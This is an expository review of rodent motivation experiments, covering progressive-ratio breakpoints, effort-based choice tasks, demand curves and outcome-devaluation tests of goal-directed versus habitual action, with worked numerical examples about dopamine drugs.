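Perseveration (repeating an action after it stops being useful) can raise the breakpoint. The Huntington's study measured it by counting the presses rats made after a pellet arrived but before they collected it. Those presses did not count toward the next pellet. If a treatment increases both these presses and the breakpoint, the rat may be having trouble stopping.

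A change in the rat's sense of time is harder to detect. Rivera and colleagues point out that effort and delay rise together on a progressive ratio. A drug that made time seem to pass more slowly could therefore lower the breakpoint without changing how the rat feels about food or pressing.

### Pauses, running rates and a model of the session

The breakpoint depends on one moment near the end of the session, but the rest of the session is informative too. For each requirement, an experimenter can measure the pause before the first press and the running rate, which is the number of presses divided by the time from the end of that pause to the last press. Bradshaw and Killeen's 2012 model uses these measures and has separate parameters for motivation and movement.

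Let T be the total time the rat took to earn the previous reward, including the pause. The model predicts the next pause and the next running rate:

pause = T₀ + kT

running rate = 1 / [δ(1 + T/a)]

T₀ is the shortest pause, and k determines how much the pause grows when the previous reward took a long time. The parameter δ is the minimum time the rat needs to make one press. The parameter a is how long one reward keeps the animal active, and the modelers use it as an index of the reward's value. *Activation of Ventral Tegmental Area 5-HT2C Receptors Reduces Incentive Motivation*, which applied the model to mice, describes δ as the "motor" parameter and a as the "motivational" one.

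Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues give average values for hungry rats working for sucrose of 3.33 seconds for T₀, 0.51 for k, 23.4 seconds for a and 0.21 seconds for δ. Suppose an imaginary rat with these values takes five seconds to earn its first reward, the session lasts 40 minutes, and a five-minute pause counts as stopping. According to the equations, the rat finishes the 145-press requirement and runs out of time on the next one. Now suppose Drug G halves a, and Drug H raises δ to 0.38 seconds.

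| | a (seconds) | δ (seconds) | Presses per second at a requirement of 4 | Presses per second at a requirement of 50 | Breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 23.4 | 0.21 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 145 |
| Drug G | 11.7 | 0.21 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 95 |
| Drug H | 23.4 | 0.38 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 95 |

The two drugs lower the breakpoint equally but differ mainly at the start of the session. The rat on Drug H presses slowly from the beginning, while the rat on Drug G starts at close to its usual rate and falls behind as rewards become less frequent. Wise interpreted the pimozide results the same way.

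Experiments mostly support using a to measure motivation and δ to measure movement. Free feeding lowered a and left δ unchanged, as expected if it affected motivation and not movement. Larger amounts of sucrose raise a, and drugs that block dopamine receptors lower it. Clozapine and cyproheptadine, which can cause sedation, raise δ.

The model can also detect differences that the breakpoint misses. In the control sessions, the motivational parameter, *a*, was 70 seconds for corn oil and 23 for sucrose, but the breakpoints were similar. Rats also paused for longer after the oil, perhaps because they were grooming it off their faces. THC, the main active compound in cannabis, raised *a* for sucrose from 23 to about 31 seconds at a dose of 1 mg/kg, again with no reliable change in breakpoint. It did not raise *a* for corn oil or ordinary food pellets. Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that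 THC might make sweet things taste sweeter by acting on the taste buds, so even when only the motivational parameter changes, the cause may be a change in taste.

A single motivational parameter cannot show whether a rat values the food less or finds the work more unpleasant, an ambiguity that also remained in the reward-mountain experiments. The model also leaves out the short pauses between runs of presses within one requirement. If a less motivated rat took more of these pauses, the fitted δ would rise and the experimenter might wrongly diagnose a motor problem. Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it may not matter much on progressive ratios, because hunger did not change δ.

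### Make the animal hold the lever down

A restless animal may reach a high breakpoint just by pressing a lot. Bailey and colleagues designed the progressive hold-down task to deal with this. A mouse must hold the lever down for a set time to earn a drop of evaporated milk, and if it lets go too early, the timer resets. The first reward takes a two-second hold, and each later one takes 13% longer, so the tenth takes 6 seconds and the twentieth about 20. The mice first learned to hold the lever for unpredictable times, which averaged half a second at the start of training and ten seconds by the end.

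The experimenters counted holds longer than two seconds separately from shorter ones, which could not earn a reward. When they restricted the mice's food, the mice earned many more rewards, their long holds became longer, and the number of short holds rose slightly. Raising the concentration of a sucrose reward from 5% to 40% also lengthened the long holds but did not affect the number of short ones. The task therefore responds to hunger and reward quality much as a progressive ratio does.

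On a progressive ratio, eight mice given 1 mg/kg of methamphetamine pressed about 16 times a minute instead of 11 and earned more rewards. On the hold-down task, 13 other mice given the drug made an average of 167 failed presses per session, up from 31, and did not earn reliably more rewards. Their long holds did not get longer. Bailey and colleagues concluded that the drug increased arousal but not goal-directed motivation.

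The evidence for increased arousal is strong, but the evidence that motivation stayed the same is weaker. The drugged mice kept working for about 113 minutes instead of 63, which could reflect a greater desire for milk. A mouse that wanted the milk more but could not keep still might produce the same results. Bailey and colleagues use "goal-directed" for any sustained effort that can earn the reward. They did not test whether the holds depended on the current value of the milk, so some holds could have been habits.

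The comparison is less informative when a treatment reduces performance. Lower scores on both tasks could mean that the mouse is less motivated or that its forelegs are weak.

### Model every choice

At half that dose, methamphetamine made mice check the food tray more often during a progressive-ratio session but did not change their breakpoints. Ihara and colleagues noticed that mice often poked their noses into the tray before they had finished the requirement. In one set of sessions, the mice did this about 183 times on average while earning about 15 pellets. In another group of 16 mice, the drug raised the number of these checks from 117 to 218 per session. The number of pellets went from 16.3 to 17.3, which was not a reliable difference.

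To interpret this, the researchers fitted a model to every choice a mouse made between the working lever, an inactive lever and the food tray. In the model, each action has a value, Q, which changes after the mouse tries it:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the action brought food and 0 if it did not, and α is the learning rate. Each action also has a choice trace, C, which goes up when the mouse chooses that action and fades when it chooses something else. The chance of choosing an action is proportional to e^(βQ + φC), where β determines how closely choices follow the values and φ determines whether the mouse tends to repeat the action or avoid repeating it. The experimenter can therefore separate perseveration from the value of pressing.

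A model with choice traces fitted the data far better than one without them. The learning rate was tiny, but setting it to zero made the fit slightly worse. As the session went on, the model predicted less and less disappointment when a mouse found the tray empty. Ihara and colleagues tested this by measuring dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and found that the dips after an empty check did get smaller.

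In the fitted model, methamphetamine raised the values of all three actions at the start of the session, including pressing the inactive lever. It did not reliably change the learning rate or the tendency to repeat an action. An equal rise in all three values would not have changed the initial choices, so the extra checks must come from the somewhat larger rise for the food tray. That could mean the mice expected food more strongly, but the rise for a lever that never produces food looks more like general activation.

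The model cannot predict a breakpoint because it has no mechanism for stopping. It also treats each press as one choice regardless of how long it takes, so it would not detect slowing that is purely motor. It therefore works best alongside measures of pauses and running rates.

### Let the animal start again

In an ordinary progressive-ratio session, an animal decides to quit only once. Rivera and colleagues gave rats a second lever that reset the requirement to one press. Pressing it also removed both levers for 10 seconds in some sessions and 60 seconds in others. The rats could make many smaller decisions to quit, and the experimenters could see how the rats traded effort against delay.

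There is a best time to reset. Suppose a rat earns n pellets before each reset, presses p times per second, takes h seconds to eat each pellet and waits D seconds after resetting. Its rate of reward is

n / [D + hn + n(n + 1)/(2p)]

This is highest when n is close to the square root of 2pD. A rat that presses twice a second should therefore reset after about 6 pellets when the delay is 10 seconds and after about 15 when it is 60 seconds.

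The rats waited longer before resetting when the delay was longer. They earned an average of 328 pellets in 45 minutes with the short delay and 210 with the long one, compared with 67 on the ordinary schedule. Fullness probably did not slow the rats on the ordinary schedule, since they could eat almost five times as much in the same time when the food took less work.

The number of pellets that rats earned before resetting correlated strongly with the best number for their own pressing speed, but they worked past the best point in 85 of 87 sessions. Foraging animals make a similar mistake, often staying too long in a patch where food is running out. Rats with high breakpoints on the ordinary schedule also tended to work longer before resetting, so the two tasks probably measure something in common.

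This task could be useful for testing drugs because the best time to reset does not depend on the value of a pellet. A drug that only made pellets less valuable should not change that time, although the rat might do less work overall. A drug that made pressing more unpleasant should lead the rat to reset sooner, and one that made waiting more unpleasant should lead it to reset later. Motor slowing complicates this, because a rat that presses half as fast should reset after about 30% fewer pellets even if its motivation is unchanged. The experimenter can correct for pressing speed, but a loss of motivation may also slow the rat down. The task offers only one kind of food, whereas in *Dopaminergic Modulation of Effort-Related Choice Behavior* (Randall, Pardo and colleagues, 2012), rats on a progressive ratio could leave the lever and eat free but less appealing chow.

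## Offer an easier alternative: effort-based choice tests

An ordinary progressive ratio test offers only one food, so when a rat stops pressing the lever for it, the experimenter cannot tell whether the rat is still hungry. An effort-based choice test adds a second food that is less appealing but takes less work. If a drugged rat leaves the lever and eats the second food, it still has an appetite and can still walk, chew and swallow.

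### Lever pressing or free chow

John Salamone's laboratory published the lever-and-chow task in 1991. A hungry rat can press a lever five times for a high-carbohydrate pellet, which it prefers, or eat ordinary laboratory chow off the floor. The experimenter counts the presses and weighs the leftover chow. In half an hour, a well-trained rat typically presses the lever more than 1,200 times, enough for 240 pellets (about 11 grams), and eats only 1 or 2 grams of chow.

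In the 1991 experiment, 0.1 mg/kg of the dopamine blocker haloperidol greatly reduced pressing, but the rats ate more chow. Injecting 3.5 to 7 micrograms into the nucleus accumbens had the same effect, as did depleting the region's dopamine with a toxin. Rats that had eaten beforehand also pressed less, but they ate less chow.

Tetrabenazine, which stops neurons from storing dopamine, produces the same switch from lever to chow. At 0.75 mg/kg it lowers dopamine outside cells in the accumbens by about 75%, according to Salamone and Correa. Appetite suppressants do not produce the switch. *Dopamine antagonists alter response allocation but do not suppress appetite for food* (Salamone, Arizzi, Sandoval and colleagues, 2002) compared two dopamine blockers with fenfluramine, which reduces appetite by acting on serotonin. Fenfluramine reduced pressing without increasing chow intake.

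Chow intake has not risen in every experiment. In *Comparison of acute treatment with delayed-onset versus rapid-acting antidepressants on effort-related choice behaviour*, tetrabenazine reduced pressing and raised chow intake, but haloperidol only reduced pressing. In *Inhibition of Catechol-O-methyltransferase Does Not Alter Effort-Related Choice Behavior*, 16 mice earned less strawberry milk on 0.1 mg/kg of haloperidol, but the increase in their chow intake was statistically reliable only after adjusting for how much each mouse ate on days without an injection. Unchanged chow intake is weaker evidence than a rise, because an animal that earns less food should be hungrier and has more time to eat chow.

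Even a clear switch to chow has several possible explanations, so experimenters add two controls. In one test they remove the chow, and in another they offer both foods free.

| What the drug does | Presses with chow available | Chow eaten | Presses without chow | Choice when both foods are free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces appetite for all food | Fewer | Less | Fewer | Same preference, smaller meal |
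| Makes the rat unable to press properly | Fewer | More | Fewer | Unchanged |
| Makes the rat less willing to press | Fewer | More | Nearly as many | Unchanged |
| Makes pellets less appealing | Fewer | More | Somewhat fewer | Weaker preference for pellets |

Cousins and Salamone (1994), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine depletions in rats affect relative response allocation*, tested the same rats with chow on some days and without it on others. *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine and the Rate of Operant Lever Pressing* (1998), a review from Salamone's laboratory, reports that dopamine-depleted rats pressed much less and ate more chow when chow was available. It also reports that without chow, their pressing did not drop significantly overall, although the most severely depleted rats pressed slightly less. The rats could therefore press at close to their usual rate when they had no other way to eat.

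### When the work keeps increasing

Randall and colleagues replaced the fixed requirement with a progressive ratio. The first 15 pellets required one press each, the next 15 required two presses each, and so on. If a rat went two minutes without finishing a requirement, the lever stopped working. Rats usually began at the lever and moved to the chow as pellets required more presses.

In 32 rats, 0.1 mg/kg of haloperidol reduced the number of presses and the highest requirement reached, but did not change the average amount of chow eaten. Randall and colleagues suggest that the rats could not have eaten much more. They already ate 7 or 8 grams of chow in a normal session, and hungry rats given only chow eat about 8 grams in half an hour.

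The rats that pressed most without the drug tended to eat more chow when given it, and the four that pressed most ate an extra 3 to 6 grams. Part of that pattern could be chance, since a rat that happened to eat unusually little on its day without the drug would probably eat more on any other day.

This version is better at detecting a loss of appetite, because chow intake has further to fall. Free access to chow overnight and to pellets a few hours before the test reduced both lever pressing and chow intake. So did 8 mg/kg of AM251, an appetite suppressant that acts on cannabinoid receptors. Lower doses reduced only chow intake, so mild appetite loss can reduce chow intake before it reduces lever pressing.

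The task can also detect an increase in effort. MSX-3, which blocks a type of adenosine receptor that interacts with dopamine receptors, made rats press more at 1 and 2 mg/kg and eat less chow at the higher dose.

### A barrier in a maze

Lever pressing and eating chow involve different movements and foods. A T-maze avoids both differences because the rat runs for the same pellets on either side. Salamone, Cousins and Bucher (1994), in *Anhedonia or Anergia*, put four pellets in one arm and two in the other. For some rats, a 44-centimeter-high barrier blocked the four-pellet arm. Rats normally climb it for the larger reward.

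At 0.1 mg/kg, haloperidol made rats choose the four-pellet arm less often when the barrier was there, but it had no effect on rats that had trained without a barrier. Depleting dopamine in the accumbens had the same results. When the arms were equally easy to enter, the treated rats still preferred four pellets to two, so they could still tell the amounts apart and remember where each was.

Cousins, Atherton and colleagues (1996), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine depletions alter relative response allocation in a T-maze cost/benefit task*, tested whether dopamine-depleted rats could still climb the barrier by leaving the unobstructed arm empty for one group, so that those rats had to climb to eat. Depletion had only a modest effect on how often they chose the arm with the barrier, and they recovered by the second week. When the unobstructed arm held two pellets, depleted rats avoided the barrier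 throughout the three weeks of testing.

Another control puts a barrier in both arms. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* (2018) reviews an experiment in which haloperidol made mice favor the smaller reward only when they could reach it without climbing. When both arms had a barrier, the drug had no effect on their choices.

### Effort discounting

A single barrier tests only one level of effort. Effort discounting measures how much appeal a reward loses as the work increases. In a task Floresco's group published in 2008, a rat could press one lever once for two pellets or press another 2, 5, 10 or 20 times for four pellets. The experimenter plots the share of choices for the four-pellet lever against the number of presses it requires. Flupenthixol, another dopamine blocker, reduced that share.

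To check that the rats were not simply avoiding a longer wait, the experimenters delayed the two-pellet reward by about as long as it took to earn the larger one. Flupenthixol still made the rats choose the larger reward less often. *Impulsive actions and choices in laboratory animals and humans* includes a table of drug studies that lists reduced willingness to work at both 0.25 and 0.5 mg/kg of flupenthixol, but at 0.5 mg/kg the rats also became less willing to wait for a larger reward.

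The order of the trials can also affect the result. If the requirement always rises during a session, the rat may be choosing the easier lever because it is tired or full. *Refining the study of decision-making in animals* describes two tasks for mice, one that varied the number of responses required and one that varied the height of a target they had to rear up to reach. In the height task, the mice chose the easier option more often as the effort increased, even when the experimenters reversed or randomized the order, but in the number task this pattern disappeared when the requirement went from high to low.

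In the version based on number, haloperidol reduced choices of the larger reward and increased the number of trials on which mice made no choice. An experimenter who reported only the percentage of choices for the larger reward would miss the second effect.

### Is the work harder, or is the animal less willing?

The chow-free sessions and the empty arm rule out a complete inability to press or climb, but not a milder impairment that makes the same action more tiring. Similarly, a person with a sore knee might climb the stairs when the elevator is broken but choose the elevator whenever it works because climbing hurts.

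Salamone and Correa suggest that a loss of dopamine might make the work seem more demanding, or make the animal feel less capable of doing it. A motor deficit could also have either effect.

The timing of presses helps somewhat to separate changed motivation from changed movement. In a study they cite, tetrabenazine slightly slowed the presses within each set of five, but the larger change was an increase in long pauses, during which the rats ate chow. The total time they spent pressing and eating stayed the same. *Effects of Tetrabenazine on Temporal Parameters of High-Effort Behaviors in Male and Female Rats* (Jacdedt, 2025) found both slower pressing and longer pauses after each reward when a reward required 40 presses. Long pauses spent eating fit a change of preference, but the slower pressing could partly reflect a motor effect.

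The 1998 review reports that dopamine loss in the ventrolateral striatum, a more clearly motor region than the accumbens, impairs pressing on FR5 much more severely than accumbens dopamine loss does. Yet Salamone and Correa note that dopamine loss in the neostriatum, the larger area that includes the ventrolateral striatum, does not produce the switch to chow. This result counts against the idea that any movement problem will make a rat choose chow. It is less informative about a mild problem confined to the forelegs, which might discourage pressing but leave the rat able to eat.

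### Has the animal's taste in food changed?

A rat might also switch from pressing for pellets to eating chow because the drug made pellets less appealing. To test this, experimenters offer both foods without requiring lever presses. In one experiment, eight rats could eat either food for half an hour at each of several doses of tetrabenazine. They strongly preferred pellets, and no dose, up to 1.0 mg/kg, changed that preference or the amount they ate. Similar tests with haloperidol also found no change.

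These tests would detect a reversal of preference but could miss a smaller change. Suppose a rat values pellets at 10 and chow at 6, and the effort of pressing for pellets reduces their value by 3. The rat presses, because 7 is more than 6. If a drug lowers the value of pellets to 8, they are worth 5 after the effort, so the rat switches to chow. When neither food requires pressing, it still chooses pellets, because 8 is more than 6. A drug that instead made the effort of pressing reduce the pellets' value by 5 would give the same two results. The T-maze without a barrier has a similar weakness, since four pellets could lose some of their advantage over two and still be the better choice.

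Making the foods more alike can reduce the problem. In an experiment that the 2018 review describes, rats could press a lever seven times for a strong sucrose solution or drink a weaker one without pressing. Tetrabenazine made them press less and drink more of the weaker solution, at doses that did not alter their preference between the two solutions or their facial reactions to sucrose.

Bailey, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociating the Effects of Dopamine D2 Receptors on Effort-Based vs Value-based Decision Making*, went further and made the rewards identical. Their mice could earn the same drop of milk by pressing one lever a number of times or by holding down another for 10 seconds, so a change in the milk's value should not favor either lever. In a second task, the mice chose between a sucrose pellet and sucrose solution. The solution always required five presses, while its concentration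 and the number of presses required for the pellet varied between sessions. This measured how many presses a mouse would make to get one food instead of the other.

Haloperidol changed choices in the first task but not in the second. This is better evidence that the drug affects effort than a free-food test would provide, because the second task could have detected a change in relative value too small to reverse a preference. But a drug that made repeated pressing physically harder than holding could produce the same results. Both options in the second task involved pressing, so if the drug made every press harder, the effect on choice might have largely canceled out.

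Effort can also increase without a change in preference. Beeler, Frazier and Zhuang (2012), in *Putting desire on a budget*, gave mice a lever in their home cage that they could press for sweet food, alongside free chow. Mice with elevated dopamine worked in longer bouts and reached higher breakpoints, but they ate the same ratio of sweet food to chow. In the usual short sessions, more dopamine tends to raise the share of preferred food. The result supports the view that dopamine affects effort more than taste, but it shows that choice also depends on how and when the animal can eat.

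### Plot consumption against price

Economists describe how purchases fall as prices rise with a demand curve. For a rat, the price is the number of presses per pellet and consumption is the number of pellets it earns in a session. The curve separates how much the rat eats when food costs almost nothing from how quickly it cuts back as the price goes up. A simple version is

Q = Q₀e^(−sP)

where Q is the number of pellets, P is the price, Q₀ is what the rat would eat if pellets were free, and s is its sensitivity to price. Elasticity is the percentage change in consumption for a 1% change in price, and here it equals −sP. While sP is below 1, the rat responds to a higher price by working more in total. Above that point, it works less. Total work therefore peaks at a price of 1/s.

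In an invented example, a rat has a Q₀ of 200 pellets and an s of 0.02. Drug J halves Q₀ to 100, and Drug K raises s to 0.055.

| Presses per pellet | No drug (pellets) | Drug J | Drug K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 98 | 189 |
| 5 | 181 | 90 | 152 |
| 20 | 134 | 67 | 67 |
| 50 | 74 | 37 | 13 |
| Price at which total work peaks | 50 | 50 | 18 |

The drugs have the same effect at 20 presses per pellet, but at one press per pellet, Drug J still halves consumption while Drug K barely changes it.

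In Aberman and Salamone's results, prefeeding acted much like Drug J and dopamine depletion acted like Drug K. According to the 1998 review, prefeeding reduced pressing by about 50–60% at every requirement. The review cites the difference between prefeeding and depletion as evidence against the claim that motor problems merely hide a loss of reward. Salamone and Correa report that low doses of haloperidol and tetrabenazine also make demand more elastic.

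An animal's sensitivity to the work required for a reward depends on what else is available. The 2018 review shows that undrugged rats pressed much less for pellets when experimenters added free chow to a progressive-ratio session. Treated and untreated animals therefore need the same alternatives for their curves to be comparable.

A purely motor problem can also make a rat seem more sensitive to the number of presses required per pellet. Suppose a rat takes five seconds to eat each pellet and half a second to make each press, and works without stopping for half an hour. If a drug doubles the time per press, the rat earns 300 pellets instead of 327 when each pellet requires one press, a drop of 8%. When each pellet requires 64 presses, it earns 26 instead of 49, a drop of 46%, although it is just as willing to work. A longer session at 64 presses per pellet would let a slow but willing rat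 catch up, whereas a rat unwilling to press that many times would still stop early.

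## Lower the outcome's value and test without it: outcome devaluation

In the effort-based choice tests, the rat keeps tasting the food it earns. If prefeeding makes it press less, it may know that the lever produces food it no longer wants, or it may start pressing from habit and slow down because each pellet disappoints it. Outcome devaluation separates these possibilities. The experimenter lowers the food's value away from the lever, then counts presses in an extinction test, with no food delivered. A rat that presses less in that test must be using what it knows about the lever and the food, so researchers treat the drop as evidence of goal-directed action.

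### The steps and the reasons for them

The experimenter first trains rats, often with two levers. One lever might earn grain pellets and the other sucrose solution. Half of the rats learn the opposite pairing, so a preference for one side of the chamber does not distort the result.

The next step is to devalue one of the foods. In *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* (2024), rats spent an hour in a separate cage with either 25 grams of pellets or 100 milliliters of sucrose solution. They then spent ten minutes in the test chamber with both levers and no food. On a second day, they filled up on the other food and took the same test.

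The rats eat in a separate cage so that the disgusting food never follows a lever press. If it did, the experience could directly weaken the habit, which is the link between seeing the lever and pressing it. The rat would then press less without knowing anything about what the lever produces. *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze* (Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor, 2018) gives this as the reason for keeping the devalued food away from the response during both devaluation and testing.

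The experimenter also has to confirm that the food lost value, usually by offering it freely and measuring how much the animal eats. Otherwise, a rat that keeps pressing may still want the food. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (*The evaluation of devaluation*, 2026) warn that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. The animal must also be able to tell the foods apart. Manusky, Green and colleagues (*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, 2026) used chocolate and vanilla versions of the same nutrition drink, so they checked this in eight separate mice. After 90 minutes with one flavor, the mice drank more of the other.

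When food is left out of the test, the rat also learns that the levers no longer deliver it, so it presses both less and a real difference between them becomes harder to see. Extinction tests are therefore short, often ten minutes. Many experimenters then run a reacquisition test, in which pressing delivers food again, to check that the devalued food no longer sustains pressing.

An experiment in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex dissociates outcome devaluation* shows how different the two tests are. Half of the 32 rats had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. All of the rats pressed a lever for either pellets or sucrose solution and received the other food free in separate sessions. The experimenters then made half of each group averse to the earned food and the other half averse to the free food.

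Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less in extinction, when pressing earned no food, whether or not they had brain damage. The difference was reliable but modest, with an F statistic of about 5 (F compares the difference between groups with the variation within them). When pressing earned food again, F was 181. Even rats that pressed entirely from habit would have shown this large drop in a test with food present, because they would have tasted the food and stopped.

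### Illness or a full stomach

To devalue a food by illness, the experimenter lets the rat eat it and then injects lithium chloride, a salt that causes nausea. After a few pairings, the rat refuses the food. The aversion lasts well beyond the test, so experimenters usually compare groups of rats instead of testing each rat before and after devaluation. The groups need the same number of injections, since a rat that has recently been ill may press less for any food.

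Devaluing a food by specific satiety takes an hour or less. A rat that has eaten its fill of grain pellets wants them less but will still drink sucrose. The effect wears off, so the same rat can be tested in both conditions, with retraining in between. Prefeeding also reduces general hunger, so in the control condition the rat has to fill up on a different food. If a drug reduces appetite, treated rats may eat less during prefeeding, so the food loses less value, which could be mistaken for a loss of goal-directed control.

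Kosaki and colleagues used satiety to compare two ways of finding food in a maze. During training, rats always started from the same arm and could learn either to go to a certain place or to make a certain turn. In the test, they started from the opposite arm, so the two strategies led to different places, neither of which had food. After eating ordinary laboratory chow, 14 of the 24 rats went to the old place and 10 made the old turn. After eating the pellets they had worked for in the maze, only 6 went to the old place and 18 made the old turn. They took about as long to finish as before, so timing them would not have revealed the change.

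### A failure, then a success

The earliest devaluation experiments with lever pressing found no effect. In the first of two experiments Christopher Adams published in 1980, rats pressed a lever for sucrose pellets on a variable-interval schedule, and Adams then paired the sucrose with lithium chloride. The rats ate much less sucrose afterward, so the devaluation had worked, but they pressed no less in extinction. They pressed much less once the lever produced sucrose again.

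In the second experiment, rats could move between two chambers, one with a lever for sucrose and the other with a lever for food pellets. An aversion to sucrose changed neither their pressing in the sucrose chamber during extinction nor the time they spent there. Adams's results suggested that pressing can be independent of the reward's current value.

A year later, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found the opposite. Hungry rats pressed for one type of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other type free. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the earned pellets, and the control group to the free ones. In extinction, the experimental group pressed less.

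The free pellets made this a strong control. Every rat had been ill and had an aversion to a food it had received during training, so neither the illness nor the aversion could explain why one group pressed less. The groups differed only in whether the lever had earned the devalued food. In the first experiment, the rats received the two foods on separate days, so the lever sessions could have come to signal the earned food. In the second, the foods alternated within each session, and the result was the same. A reacquisition test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

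### Why the schedule matters

Perez and Dickinson point out that the early failures, including Adams's, all used interval schedules, whereas the 1981 experiments used a variable ratio. In 1983, Dickinson's laboratory compared the two schedules directly, setting the ratio schedule so that each press was as likely to produce food as on the interval schedule. After devaluation, only the rats trained on the ratio schedule pressed less.

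The experimenters then matched how often the two groups received food, and again only the ratio-trained rats were sensitive to devaluation. The interval-trained rats pressed more slowly in this comparison, so each of their presses was more likely to produce food. A high chance of reward per press is therefore not what makes an action goal-directed.

In 2010, Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats on interval schedules with two levers that earned different foods. These rats remained sensitive to devaluation, even when only one lever was present in the test. Rats trained with one lever on the same schedule, and given the second food free, were insensitive. Interval schedules reward pausing, because food is more likely to be ready after a longer wait. But both groups trained on such a schedule, so the reward for pausing could not explain the insensitivity either.

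Perez and Dickinson propose that a rat learns what a lever does by comparing recent stretches of time to see whether it got more food when it pressed more. The table shows how much evidence of this link the rat gets from the two schedules in the earlier example, one requiring five presses per pellet and the other with an average interval of one minute.

| Presses in one minute | Pellets on the ratio schedule | Pellets on the interval schedule |
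|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 6 | 0.97 |

A rat that presses between 10 and 30 times a minute on the interval schedule has little evidence that pressing matters. If there are two levers, it spends some time at the other one, so its memory includes periods when it neither pressed the first lever nor received that lever's food. This makes the connection between pressing and food obvious again. People also seem to notice the difference between schedules. In an experiment by Reed that Perez and Dickinson cite, participants judged a key press more effective at producing a reward on a ratio schedule than on an interval schedule, even when the rewards were equally frequent.

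### Why the amount of training matters

Long training can make a response insensitive to devaluation. In one of Manusky and colleagues' experiments, 27 mice learned to press a lever for a nutrition drink. They then trained on an interval schedule averaging 30 seconds, some for two days and others for seven. Before each extinction test, the mice had 45 minutes with either the flavor they had earned or a different one. Those with two days of training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavor, but those with seven days pressed about equally in both tests. Inhibiting the dorsolateral striatum, a region that habits depend on, restored the overtrained animals' sensitivity to devaluation.

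Seven days of training does not produce a habit in every task. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) reports that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after hundreds of rewards on interval schedules, probably because the task included several responses and outcomes. Findings conflict on whether long training with ratio schedules produces a habit. The movement may matter too, since rats with long training on two tasks have become insensitive when pressing a lever but not when pulling a chain.

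These effects should guide the choice of design. If an experimenter expects a lesion to abolish goal-directed control, untreated rats must be sensitive to devaluation, so two levers, ratio schedules and short training make sense. If the experimenter expects the lesion to strengthen goal-directed control, untreated rats need to be insensitive, which calls for one lever, an interval schedule and long training. *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* (2025) used both designs. Some rats trained on two levers with ratio schedules, and satiety devalued the food. Others had two sessions a day on one lever with interval schedules, and illness devalued the food. The first design alone might not have revealed an increase in goal-directed control, because untreated rats were likely to be sensitive to devaluation already.

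### Reading a two-lever test

Suppose a rat has learned to press the left lever for grain pellets and the right lever for sucrose. It fills up on grain and then takes a ten-minute extinction test. Before any treatment, it presses the sucrose lever 30 times and the grain lever 10 times. The experimenter can summarize the result with the devaluation index from *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*:

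index = (V − D) / (V + D)

V is the number of presses for the food that kept its value, and D is the number for the devalued food. An index of 0 means the rat pressed both levers equally, and an index of 1 means it pressed only for the valued food. The table shows two possible results after an intervention, such as a drug or a lesion.

| | Presses for valued food | Presses for devalued food | Total | Index |
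|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 30 | 10 | 40 | 0.5 |
| After intervention L | 15 | 5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| After intervention M | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

After intervention L, the rat presses half as much but still makes three quarters of its presses for sucrose. It is slower, perhaps because its forelegs are weak or it is less motivated in general, but its choice still depends on what each lever produces and what that food is worth. After intervention M, it presses as much as before but no longer favors the valued food. A general motor problem would not explain this. The rat may be pressing from habit, but several other failures could produce the same counts.

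The two-lever test controls for general slowing because both presses need nearly the same movement and the rat makes them in the same session. If an intervention multiplies both counts by the same factor, f, the index stays the same:

(fV − fD) / (fV + fD) = (V − D) / (V + D)

With one lever, the experimenter has to compare different groups or different days, and the animals may also differ in alertness or health. If the experimenter tested intervention L with one lever, and only after devaluing its food, they would see presses fall from 10 to 5. That could mean the rat had become more sensitive to devaluation or was just slower.

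The index does not remove every motor effect. If a drug prevented the rat from making more than 15 presses on either lever, the original 30 and 10 would become 15 and 10, and the index would fall to 0.2 without any change in what the rat knew or wanted. An intervention that weakened only the left foreleg could also favor one lever, so the pairings of lever and food need to vary between rats. The index is also unreliable when counts are low. A rat that presses 3 times for the valued food and once for the devalued food has an index of 0.5, but one more press for the devalued food would reduce it to 0.2.

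Manusky and colleagues define their index differently, as D / (V + D), so a score of 0.5, which indicates goal-directed control in the table, means no sensitivity to devaluation in their experiment. Lower scores mean greater sensitivity.

### The rat may need to taste the food first

Making a rat less hungry may not be enough to lower the value of food in an extinction test. Rats that learn to press while hungry often press just as much after eating freely if they have never tasted the pellets on a full stomach. If they have, they press less. Dickinson and Balleine call this process incentive learning. The animal learns what an outcome is worth in a particular state by consuming it in that state.

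*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) showed the same effect with thirst. Thirty-two rats first drank a flavored sugar or starch solution, half while thirsty and half while not. All then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the solution. Before the extinction test, half of each group could drink as much water as they liked. The table gives presses in the test as a percentage of presses in the last training session.

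| State in which the rat first drank the solution | Thirsty during the test | Not thirsty during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| Not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

Rats that were not thirsty during the test pressed less only if they had previously drunk the solution while not thirsty. When pressing earned the solution again, rats that were no longer thirsty pressed relatively less regardless of their earlier experience, so quenching their thirst had made the solution less rewarding.

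Each group had only eight rats, and 40% is not far below 53%. The statistical evidence comes from comparing the 40% group with the other three combined. A second experiment provides better evidence because it compared two actions in the same animals. Thirty-six rats drank one solution while thirsty and another while not thirsty, then learned to press a lever for one and pull a chain for the other. When they were no longer thirsty, they cut back on the action that earned the solution they had first drunk while not thirsty. A general loss of drive would have reduced both actions.

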